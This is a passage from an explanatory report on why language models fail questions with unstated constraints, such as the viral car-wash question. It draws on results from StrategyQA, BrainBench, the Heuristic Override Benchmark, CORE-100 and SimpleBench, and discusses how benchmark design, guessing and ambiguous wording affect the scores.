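StrategyQA clearly separated the models of 2022. With chain of thought, PaLM scored from 53.5% to 77.8%, depending on model size. The evidence for later models is much weaker. CodeSOTA's *StrategyQA Benchmark*, a leaderboard page, lists GPT-4o at 82.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.8%. The entries are dated December 2025 but cite no source, and both models came out in 2024. On a test of 490 questions, a gap of 2.3 points would be too small to show which model is better.

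Researchers still use StrategyQA to study small models. For example, *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) included 687 of its questions in an analysis of written reasoning in models such as Llama 3.2 3B. The dataset is probably a poor way to rank today's best models, because some of its official answers are doubtful, which leaves little room for scores above the low nineties. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in training.

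### Carrying out steps without writing them

Two studies from 2025 isolate the work of carrying out steps. Their questions state every step, and the models have to answer immediately.

In Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, which had 500 invented people and 20 relations, the models needed ten times as many training questions for each link added to a chain. Models trained on too little data answered at most about 6% of the longer questions correctly, but accuracy jumped above 90% once they had enough.

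This growth is steep, but slower than that of the number of possible questions, which multiplies by 20 with each added link. The successful models had trained on half of all possible two-link questions, a quarter of the three-link ones and an eighth of the four-link ones, so they had learned a method that worked on new combinations. When Yao and colleagues taught the shorter chains first, the four-link questions needed only five times the basic amount of data instead of a hundred.

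A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. To see how the models followed the chain, the researchers also replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a different question and measured the effect on the answer. The identity of the first person in the chain mattered most at the first layer, the second person mainly at the second and third layers, and later people at deeper ones. The model was looking up one link after another as the question moved through the layers. Models with fewer layers therefore struggled with long chains. On the smaller dataset, three-layer models reached 96% accuracy on two-link questions but only 38% on four-link ones.

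Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers *L* needed for a chain of *k* links. It holds if the model's attention pattern, meaning which words it draws on, doesn't depend on the person in question:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the number of bits used for each internal number, *d* is the width of the layers, and *H* is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. In a model of fixed width and precision, the limit rises in proportion to the length of the chain, but it is very loose. For the model in the main experiments, with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula gives a minimum of less than two layers for a four-link chain. The evidence that depth matters at realistic sizes comes from the experiments.

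*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses short chains of arithmetic, such as *m* = 16 − 5, *z* = *m* − 11, *b* = *z* + 22. A solver can work out *m*, then *z*, then *b*, or it can ignore the variables and string the numbers together as 16 − 5 − 11 + 22, which also gives the correct answer, 22. Subtracting a variable reveals this shortcut. If the middle line is *z* = 11 − *m* instead, the correct answer is still 22, but stringing the numbers together gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44.

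A small model trained on problems whose lines were always in order learned to work step by step. Its training problems had at most five steps, yet it solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. A model trained on shuffled lines learned the shortcut. On five-step problems with the lines in order, it scored 92% when no line subtracted a variable, 20% when one line did, and 4% when two did. The step-by-step model's accuracy hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables, so subtraction doesn't make the problems much harder for a solver that works in sequence.

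Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading models of 2024 when they asked for an immediate answer. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30% of those with two. It scored higher than that even on nine-step problems with none, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. The researchers inferred that GPT-4o was probably using a shortcut too, though for that model their only evidence was its answers.

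A model that answers an implicit question immediately has to find the steps and carry them out in a single pass. It can't look up a melting point before it has worked out that it needs one. If it handles links one layer at a time, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, finding the steps uses layers that the look-ups also need. A model might then manage each job separately but fail when it has to do both. Neither study tested this, since their questions named every step, but it would explain how a model could list the right relations when asked for them and still answer wrongly. Writing the steps out eases the problem, because the model can read each written step on its next pass.

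The arithmetic results suggest another way a model can fail. The problem stated every step, so GPT-4o didn't have to find any, but it still seems to have combined the numbers in a way that usually, but not always, works. A model facing an implicit question might likewise be able to work out the right steps but instead answer from a pattern that the wording happens to fit.

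## The view that a familiar cue overrides what the model knows

On a third view, models often fail implicit questions because a familiar cue in the wording misleads them. The model has learned which answer usually goes with that cue, and it gives that answer instead of using a fact that it could have stated if asked.

A score below chance is one sign of such a failure, because a misleading cue should pull the model toward the wrong answer. A model that merely fails to find the missing step or carry it out should have no particular bias toward that answer, so it should get about half of two-option questions right.

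### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants the car-wash question. All four recommended walking, as Li and colleagues recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The post soon reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger test, described in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper sent the question to each model without any other instructions and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five chose to drive every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 did so at least once, and 33 never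 did.

The two rounds agree closely, although Wunderlich describes the second as worse. In the second round, the models gave 106 right answers in 530 tries, or 20%. At that rate, a single try each would produce 10 or 11 right answers, and the first round produced 11. The number of models counted as correct fell to five in the second round because each model had to be right ten times in a row. Ten tries are too few to show that a model can never answer correctly. A model that is right a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting all ten wrong.

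As the view predicts, a score of 20% is far below the 50% that guessing would give. People scored much higher, with 71.5% of 10,000 choosing to drive when a survey company asked them the same question. However, the 53 models include nine Claude models and 12 from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share much of their training, so the results are not 53 independent pieces of evidence.

The models' explanations also fit this view. Most wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Some models mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway". Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. One of its right answers explained that the car has to be at the car wash, while a wrong one mentioned only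 how short the walk was. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it.

Other answers fit this view less well. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. That answer accounts for the need for the car but not for the fact that walking leaves it at home. Perplexity's Sonar answered on the first try that the user should drive, on the grounds that producing the food that fuels a walk causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. On the next ten tries it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. As the false claim about Lionel Messi showed, a model's written reasoning can justify an answer that something else produced. These explanations are therefore better evidence of what the models could state than of why they gave those answers.

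### The same kind of mistake in other questions

A single question can't show how widespread the problem is. Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions for *BrainBench*, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. Tang drew the categories from failures reported by other researchers, online collections of AI mistakes, and some exploratory testing. The first category, "implicit physical constraint", has questions like the car-wash one. In one, someone whose boat needs repair asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. In another category, the tempting answer relies on something broken, such as searching online for help when the internet connection is down.

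In March 2026, Tang reported results for eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 80.3% with extended thinking and 77.3% without it. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% and 70.7% under the same two conditions, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions with an implicit physical constraint and questions that assume an impossible viewpoint were among the hardest, each averaging 40.0%.

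The examples of physical-constraint questions offer two options, so guessing would give about 50%, though Tang calls the models' 40% average "near chance". The average falls below 50% only because GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of these questions right; the other six models averaged about 53%. BrainBench therefore shows older models following the wrong cue consistently, while the newer ones seem to have been influenced by both the cue and the physical constraint.

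These figures are imprecise because each category has only five questions. The number of runs is also unclear, since the paper reports ten per question but each model's total of 300 answers fits three. With three runs, Claude Opus 4.6's 73% on physical constraints, the best score in that category, would be 11 right answers out of 15.

According to Tang, models default to the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. Walking is usually sensible when a destination is close, and a model will have seen many examples of that during training. On this account, the model knows that a car must be present to be washed but fails to apply that knowledge to the question.

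Results on the easiest category offer some support for this view. Models averaged 95.0% on questions about exponential growth, where people's first guess is often badly wrong, as in the well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in number every day until they cover a pond. Tang suggests that models have seen many such puzzles, in which case the familiar pattern includes the right answer. A question may therefore be hard for a model because it closely matches a misleading pattern from training, which is not necessarily what makes it hard for a person.

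BrainBench doesn't test this explanation directly. Tang did not measure how often each pattern appears in training data, or ask the models separately whether a car has to be at a car wash to be washed there. Some categories also seem to need a different explanation. Miscounting nested negations, for instance, has little to do with familiar situations. Since Tang wrote the questions to exploit known weaknesses, the scores don't show how often misleading cues cause mistakes in ordinary use.

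Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score only from 66.6% to 64.0%, which rules out quirks of English phrasing as the cause of the failures. If models have learned that people walk short distances, the language of the question should make little difference.

### How often cues win

Li and colleagues studied the problem more systematically with the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Each of its basic scenarios has a goal, a cue that favours one action, and a hidden constraint that rules that action out. There are four kinds of cue:

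- proximity, such as a place "only 5 minutes away"
- efficiency, such as "the quickest way"
- cost, such as "the free option"
- semantic match, where a place sounds suitable, such as a petrol station for someone who needs a tyre repaired

The hidden constraints fall into five categories. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of 14 models when the constraint applied.

| Hidden constraint | What it requires | Example | Accuracy |
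|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | The chosen means must be able to do the job | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | The service must offer what the user needs | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
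| Procedural | A step or time window must be met | The shop must be open | 81.7% |

Fifteen of the 20 possible combinations of cue and constraint produced natural everyday scenarios. The benchmark has 500 prompts. The constraint applies in 142 basic scenarios, and 141 rewritten versions remove it. Another 90 prompts vary the strength of the cue, 97 vary how openly the wording hints at the constraint, and 30 contain no conflict between the two.

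Each of the 14 models answered every prompt ten times in free text. Qwen3-32B, one of those models, graded the answers in a separate run. Two people also graded 300 answers and agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on average. Grading errors of that size could shift a score by a few points but could not produce the largest differences in the table.

Average accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios was 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The models' answers usually satisfied the hidden constraint despite the cue, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why the cue determines the answer in some cases but not others.

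Presence was the hardest kind of constraint for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on presence questions, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%. The reported percentages imply that only 18 of the 142 scenarios involve presence, so one badly written scenario could lower the average presence score by more than five points. But it would take about four such scenarios to explain the 20-point gap between that average and the average for the next-hardest kind.

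It is less clear why presence constraints are so hard. They appear only alongside proximity and efficiency cues, and proximity was the hardest kind of cue, with 74.0% accuracy against 83.3% to 91.2% for the others, so the two results come partly from the same questions. Short distances may be especially strong cues, or presence may be easy to overlook. For example, a question about carrying a sofa mentions the heavy object, but the car-wash question never mentions where the car is.

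Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the cue in 19 scenarios. In the car-wash scenario, the strong version puts the car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, the medium version about a ten-minute walk away, and the weak version about two miles away. The car has to be at the car wash in all three. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, and 12 of the 14 models improved at both steps.

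This is expected if the cue influences the answer, but it doesn't show that models notice the constraint more often when the cue is weak. Many people would drive two miles for any errand, so a model that never considered the car's location could still give the right answer. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing the car wash with an equally distant errand that doesn't require a car.

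### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues made that comparison with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability, and the researchers could read these probabilities directly instead of waiting for a written answer. They asked whether to walk or drive, added the opening "Final:" to the model's reply, and compared the probabilities of the two answers as the next word. The score is

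*s* = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE).

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A positive score means walking is more likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of walking over driving by about 2.7. Walking is therefore nine times as likely as driving at +2.2, while driving is 11 times as likely as walking at −2.4.

They first asked about a car wash 100 metres away, phrasing the question in six ways. Six of the seven models preferred walking every time, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The highest score corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. The researchers then tried two similar questions, about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three scenarios, these six models preferred the official answer, "drive", on only nine of 108 prompts.

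The tyre question is a doubtful addition, because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel, and HOB itself treats it as a mistake. The other two questions give clearer evidence.

Next, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to get coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. Plotting *s* against distance gives a curve for each errand, and there are three simple possibilities for how the two curves relate:

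1. If the need for the car had no effect, the car-wash curve would match the coffee-shop curve.
2. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero. The model would favour driving as strongly at 10 metres as at 100 kilometres.
3. If the need for the car were one consideration among several, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lie below it.

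In symbols, with *d* for distance, the third possibility is

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee shop, *d*) + δ,

where δ is a negative number that stays roughly the same at every distance.

All seven models fitted the third pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. It would be 1 if one curve were an exact shifted copy of the other. The table gives the scores at 10 metres, the average shift δ, and the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

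| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
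| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B strongly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of +8.4. For a car wash at the same distance, its score was +4.9, so the errand made a difference, but walking was still over 100 times as likely as driving. Both scores fell as the distance grew. The model first favoured driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres, where the distance alone was a fairly good reason to drive.

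### Why the one right answer is not an exception

GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance and in all six phrasings of the original question, so it would get full marks on a test that counted right answers. But its car-wash curve fell with distance and had much the same shape as its coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of 0.92.

GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, so a shift of 2.5 points was enough to make it favour driving. The same shift from Qwen3-32B's starting score of +8.4 would have left it at +5.9, still firmly in favour of walking. Changing the errand shifted Qwen3-4B's score about four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B's, but Qwen3-4B still gave the wrong answer because its initial preference for walking was so strong.

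GPT-OSS-120B's other results also suggest that it is not especially good at noticing hidden constraints. On the tyre question, it preferred walking when the shop was 10 metres away. It had the lowest overall score of the 14 models on HOB and got only 31.7% of the presence questions right. In Opper's test, it chose to drive to the car wash once in ten tries. Those tests had the model write out an answer, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the probability of its next word. But a model that reliably understood why the car must be there should have done well on them too.

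### What the curves say about the model's knowledge

The curves give the view some of its best support. Changing the errand from coffee to a car wash shifted every model towards driving, multiplying the odds of driving by about seven for GPT-OSS-20B and by over 20,000 for Qwen3-4B. The change should have made little difference if the models had simply failed to take the car into account. Something about the car-wash question favoured driving, but not strongly enough in six of the seven models.

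A model could produce the lower curve for the car-wash prompts without registering that the car has to be at the car wash. Those prompts mention the user's car and the coffee-shop prompts don't, so the model may only be associating the word "car" with "drive." A better control would mention the user's car in an errand that doesn't require it.

A sloping curve doesn't prove poor reasoning either. Li and colleagues treat a flat curve as the sign that the constraint decides a model's answer. But a sensible person might also be more certain about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, because the longer trip provides a second reason to drive. The effects of two independent pieces of evidence on the log odds add up, which would produce a shifted curve like these. The better objection to the six failing models is that their shifts were too small, because the need to bring the car should outweigh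 any preference for a short walk.

The scores may also include a general bias towards one of the two words. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, which is hard to explain as a judgement about distance. A bias that is the same for both errands cancels out when one curve is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't affect the estimated shift. But it does affect where each curve crosses zero, and therefore which models get the question right.

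The models also had to answer without writing anything first, so the experiment measures their immediate inclination, which a model might overcome if it could reason before answering. The curves don't show how the models compute their scores internally, since the researchers measured only how the output changed with the input.

A second experiment on the same models replaced parts of the question. Blanking out the distance, making it vaguer or changing it to 100 kilometres shifted every model towards driving. Altering the errand generally had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. But the comparison depended heavily on the replacement text. Among the six failing models, the effect of altering the distance ranged from 1.2 to 38 times the effect of altering the errand, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of which mattered more.

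The same pattern can also produce mostly right answers. Two further sweeps varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the needed service, and how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. Of the six models tested, five chose correctly at every price and four at every distance. The models' curves still resembled those for the matching errands without a constraint, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.94, but the shift was usually large enough to outweigh the cue. This may help explain why models did much better on HOB's scope and capability questions than on presence, though two sweeps of six models can't establish that.

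### Results for newer models

The BrainBench and HOB results include no models released after July 2026, and the car-wash question is no longer a good test of new models. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said in early 2026 that people could no longer use it because it had been on Reddit and models had learned it.

A later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, from the first half of 2026, shows the difficulty. All six models chose to take the car, but one of them, Sonar Pro, referred to the car wash test in its answer and named models that had passed it. The poll also changed the second option from "drive" to "take my car", which draws attention to the need to bring the car.

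Knowing the famous question doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. GPT-5.4 was one of the six models that chose the car, but in July 2026 it respected the constraint in only 47% of its answers to the presence questions in CORE-100, a newer benchmark from Li and colleagues.

SimpleBench, a test of common sense that includes trick questions, has scores for more recent models. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* with 76.4%, while nine people averaged 83.7%. By June 2026, Claude Fable led with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI leaderboards.

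Newer models have reached the human average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which copied the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so the top two models' lead of about three points could be due to chance. The ten-point rise in the top score since November 2025 is stronger evidence of progress.

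It is unclear how far that progress extends to misleading cues. SimpleBench's standard prompt includes instructions to think step by step and pick "the most realistic answer", but people who asked the car-wash question gave no such advice. SimpleBench also combines trick questions with questions about space, time and social situations, and an average across such different questions can hide a specific weakness. On HOB, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 84.0% on the basic scenarios overall but only 60.6% on those about presence.

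## The view that the questions are at fault

The three views so far treat "walk" as the model's mistake, while a fourth blames the question. When the car-wash challenge spread, some people on social media took the answers as proof that AI isn't very intelligent. Others, as IBM recounts, blamed the testers for writing a prompt with too little information. Marina Danilevsky, the IBM researcher who warned that models had learned the question, regards such challenges as tests of whether a model can tell what a user intends. She doubts that tricking a model into a wrong answer shows much, since "you can make a person do that."

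### What a cooperative listener would assume

People seldom ask questions whose answers are obvious. Someone standing beside a dirty car, 50 metres from a car wash, doesn't need advice on how to get there, so their asking suggests that something about the situation is unusual. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or they want to check the queue before bringing it. They may plan to wash it in their driveway and only need to buy shampoo, since "I want to wash my car" could mean washing it anywhere. The question rules out none of these cases, and "walk" is good advice in all of them.

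The University of Texas at Austin's *The Cooperative Principle and Conversational Implicature* explains the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, such as saying only what they believe to be true. When a remark taken literally seems to break a maxim, for example by being pointless, the listener looks for a reading that doesn't break it.

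Grice's idea supports two opposite conclusions about where the car is. A question about how to travel 50 metres to wash a car seems pointless, so a listener might conclude that the car is already there. But a cooperative speaker also mentions whatever the listener needs to know, and a speaker whose car was already at the car wash would say so, because nobody could guess it. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* argues that when a question mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the defaults: the user has the car with them, it runs, and they want it washed nearby.

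The case for the default assumptions is stronger. The question is odd, which suggests that something is unusual but doesn't show what. One likely explanation is that the question is a riddle, in which case the answer is "drive". If the car were already at the car wash, the user would also need a second car to drive there.

A listener who thinks the user is confused can also do better than answer the question as asked. *XYBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to questions based on misconceptions, draws on older research that distinguishes the question a person asks from the need behind it. That research recommends pointing out the misconception and addressing the need, which here is a clean car. The listener could also ask where the car is, though IBM's Chris Hay thinks constant questions would quickly annoy people.

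Some questions deserve the criticism more than others. *The Car Wash Test* mentions a version on Reddit that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away but didn't say that the user wanted to wash a car, so "walk" is a sensible answer. IBM describes another challenge from Phil Nguyen, who makes videos of chatbots answering odd questions. He said that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The expected answer was to turn it over. Unlike the usual car-wash question, which contains no false statement, this one misdescribes an ordinary cup by calling its bottom the top. If a model accepts the description and concludes that the cup is a novelty item, the question is partly at fault.

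### Whether the models had another reading in mind

If models answered "walk" because they assumed the car was somewhere else, their explanations should sometimes mention it. Opper published the reasoning for each answer, and none of the 42 wrong answers in the first round states outright that the car is already at the car wash. The closest is Claude Opus 4.5's remark that the user will have to be there anyway "to wait for or pick up your car". Fifteen of the 42 give the trouble of starting the car as a reason to walk, which makes little sense if the car is already there. One Grok model noted that the car it advised against driving was the one that needed washing.

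A few models did describe a different errand in Opper's second round. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended walking all ten times, and in five of its explanations it suggested going on foot first to look the place over, prepare or pay, which is close to what the sceptics have in mind. But in two others it wrote that the user would have to walk back after dropping off the car, which assumes that they drove there. Such explanations can be rationalisations, so they are only moderate evidence of how the models understood the question.

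A more direct check is to tell a model about the car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no right answers in 20 trials of the bare question, but six in 20 when the prompt included a user profile with the car's model, location and parking status. Doubt about where the car was might therefore explain some of the errors, but 14 answers were still wrong with the profile. The improvement may instead have come from the extra details drawing attention to the car.

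### What 10,000 people answered

If the question is ambiguous, people should disagree about it too, and they did in the survey that accompanied the 53-model test. Rapidata, a company that collects quick human judgements, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. With a sample that large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. Sceptics can fairly doubt that the question has one obvious answer when more than a quarter of people chose the other option.

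The respondents had little reason to think hard, however. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) explains that Rapidata reaches people through ads in consumer apps, where they can do a short, unpaid task instead of watching an ad. Rapidata's Jason Corkill says in VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* that 50% to 60% of users choose the task. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes an earlier project comparing images, in which sessions lasted about 12 to 15 seconds. Rapidata translated the tasks into each phone's language, included easy questions to catch inattentive people, and imposed a five-second delay on anyone who answered too fast. If the car-wash survey worked the same way, it filtered out some careless answers, but respondents still lost almost nothing by answering wrongly.

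Teikari's comparison gives a rough idea of how much carelessness matters. Rapidata's respondents got 91.6% of easy questions right when they had to pick which of two pictures matched a line of text. People from Prolific, a platform that pays its participants, got 98.0%. Suppose a share *g* of Rapidata's respondents guess at random and the rest always get the picture questions right. Then 1 − *g*/2 = 0.916, so *g* is about 0.17. If the same share guessed on the car-wash question, the proportion *q* of attentive people who chose "drive" satisfies

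0.715 = 0.17/2 + 0.83*q*,

which makes *q* about 76%. But careless readers might not guess at random. If they all noticed the 50 metres and pressed "walk", the figure for attentive people would be 0.715/0.83, or about 86%. Carelessness at this rate would therefore still leave 14% to 24% of attentive people choosing "walk". It could explain more if people read a text question less carefully than they look at pictures. Respondents only pressed a button, so the result doesn't show whether they had another reading in mind or were misled by the short distance.

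Even taken at face value, the survey results don't justify the models' answers, because the models chose "drive" far less often than people did. If ambiguity explains both results, the models must usually resolve it the opposite way from most people.

### How designers screen out contestable questions

A fairer test would use questions that careful people agree on. Li and colleagues built CORE-100 for this purpose. Each scenario has an Active version, in which the hidden constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit removes it. Five people from a trained group of 22 rated each version. They could answer "both", "depends" or "neither" instead of choosing an action. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five preferred the same action, no more than one abstained, and average confidence was at least 3.5 out of 5.

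In the 100 scenarios that passed, raters chose the constraint-respecting action in 96.5% of ratings of the Active versions but only 9.8% of ratings of the Removed versions, so they weren't simply favouring the cautious option.

The 96.5% figure is biased upward because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. Any Active version with two or more dissenters was dropped, so the figure could not have fallen below 80%. If raters had independently chosen the constraint-respecting action 80% of the time on every candidate, average agreement would have been 89% on the candidates that happened to receive four or five votes. A fair estimate would require new raters to judge the finished set.

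Li and colleagues left 41 of the 141 candidate questions out of the benchmark, some because the questions were faulty. One assumed that household bleach was unsuitable for a swimming pool. People can use it to chlorinate a pool, so a model that recommended it could have lost a mark for a correct answer. Another depended on the post office's appointment rules for passports, which aren't common knowledge, and raters recommended walking there however the researchers worded the question. A question about watch batteries was a problem because many jewellery shops replace them, and raters' average confidence was only 2.8. The researchers also dropped a medical scenario because many urgent-care clinics treat simple fractures.

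The car-wash question itself apparently failed validation. One of the 15 candidates that failed even after a rewrite is labeled A1-001, the same label the car-wash scenario has in HOB, the researchers' broader benchmark. The published list doesn't show which requirement each candidate failed to meet, so the raters may have agreed about driving to the car wash and objected to another version of the scenario.

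Raters also found many of the accepted questions slightly unnatural. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but lowered the threshold to 3 because a threshold of 4 would have excluded every scenario that met the other requirements. A listener could therefore reasonably suspect that even an accepted question was a puzzle.

Other methods of screening can let more ambiguity through. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Experts wrote the first examples. Language models then generated more and checked whether each one was sound and read naturally. The researchers tested the requests on another model, kept those it failed, and had the rest rewritten to make the impossibility harder to notice.

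Keeping only the questions that a model fails also tends to keep faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of candidate questions are faulty, and the model fails all of these and 20% of the sound ones. Faulty questions would then make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, of those kept. SaliTrap's automatic checks may catch most faulty questions, but its scores, which range from 8.8% to 54.8% across 12 models, are harder to interpret than scores on questions that several people have answered independently.

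### Errors on questions that people agree about

Ambiguity can explain some of the wrong answers to a single question, but it explains the pattern of errors on CORE-100 less well. On average, the ten models tested respected the constraint in 73% of their answers to the 16 Active scenarios about presence, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on presence and 100% on each of the other four kinds. One scenario asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The models chose to drive 46% of the time on average, although at least four of the five raters had preferred driving.

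A sceptic could reply that questions about presence are unusually open to other readings. The car might already be at the tyre shop, but it is hard to think of an unstated fact that would let someone carry a sofa home on foot. The models also had to choose one of two actions, so they couldn't answer "depends" as the raters could.

But the ratings make this explanation unlikely. Only about 18 of the 500 ratings of Active versions did not favour the constraint-respecting action, and no scenario had more than one such rating. Even if every presence scenario had one, the raters would still have favoured the constraint-respecting action 80% of the time on those scenarios. Five of the ten models scored lower, between 28% and 69%.

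Other models did well with the same wording. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected action every time on the presence scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. If the weaker models read the questions differently, they chose a reading that the raters and these four models rarely chose. That would mean they failed to understand what the user wanted, and Danilevsky thinks such challenges test that ability. However, the perfect scores don't prove that either model considered where the car was, since a general preference for driving could also produce them.

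## Whether a right answer can come from guessing or from the wording

A model that generally prefers driving would get full marks on the car-wash question, and right answers on other tests raise a similar doubt. Li and colleagues call a correct answer to a hidden-constraint question "ambiguous evidence" because a model can reach it without considering the constraint.

Geva and colleagues, who rely on accuracy in StrategyQA, also worried about shortcuts and took several precautions against them. The disagreement is about how well such precautions work. A right answer is evidence that a model inferred the missing step only if guessing or relying on cues in the wording would probably have produced a wrong answer.

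### What guessing can earn

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of two-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives

*k* = 2*a* − 1.

By this formula, RoBERTa's score of 63.6% when given only StrategyQA's questions corresponds to knowing 27% of the answers, and the experts' 87% to knowing 74%. The correction doubles the gap from 23 points to 47.

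The formula assumes that guesses are right half the time. On StrategyQA, where 53.9% of the test answers are "no", a model that answered "no" whenever it was unsure would guess right slightly more often. A score of 63.6% would then correspond to knowing only 21% of the answers. The assumption fails when a cue leads a model to favour the wrong answer. For the 20% correct in Opper's second round on the car-wash question, the formula gives an impossible *k* of −60%.

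Asking the same question repeatedly can also detect guessing. A model that picks between two answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If all 53 models in Opper's test had guessed this way, there would have been only a 5% chance of even one getting all ten right, but five did. The 33 models that never chose "drive" weren't guessing at random either, since ten wrong answers in a row are just as unlikely.

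Asking a question repeatedly can't expose a fixed preference. A model that always favours driving will get the car-wash question right ten times out of ten, whether or not its reasoning accounts for where the car is. Changing the order of the options, as Li and colleagues did across the scenarios in CORE-100, prevents a model from benefiting from a habit of picking the first one, but not from a preference for driving. That preference shows up only on questions where driving is wrong.

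Requiring ten right answers in a row also penalizes models that are good but inconsistent. A model that is right 90% of the time on each try passes only 35% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore used the average over all tries as their main measure for HOB, since the stricter measure mixes reasoning with consistency.

### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

The classic warning that wording can give away the answer comes from a test of unstated premises. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) takes its arguments from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each argument gives a reason for a claim but omits the premise that connects them, called a warrant. The test-taker must choose which of two possible warrants makes the reason support the claim.

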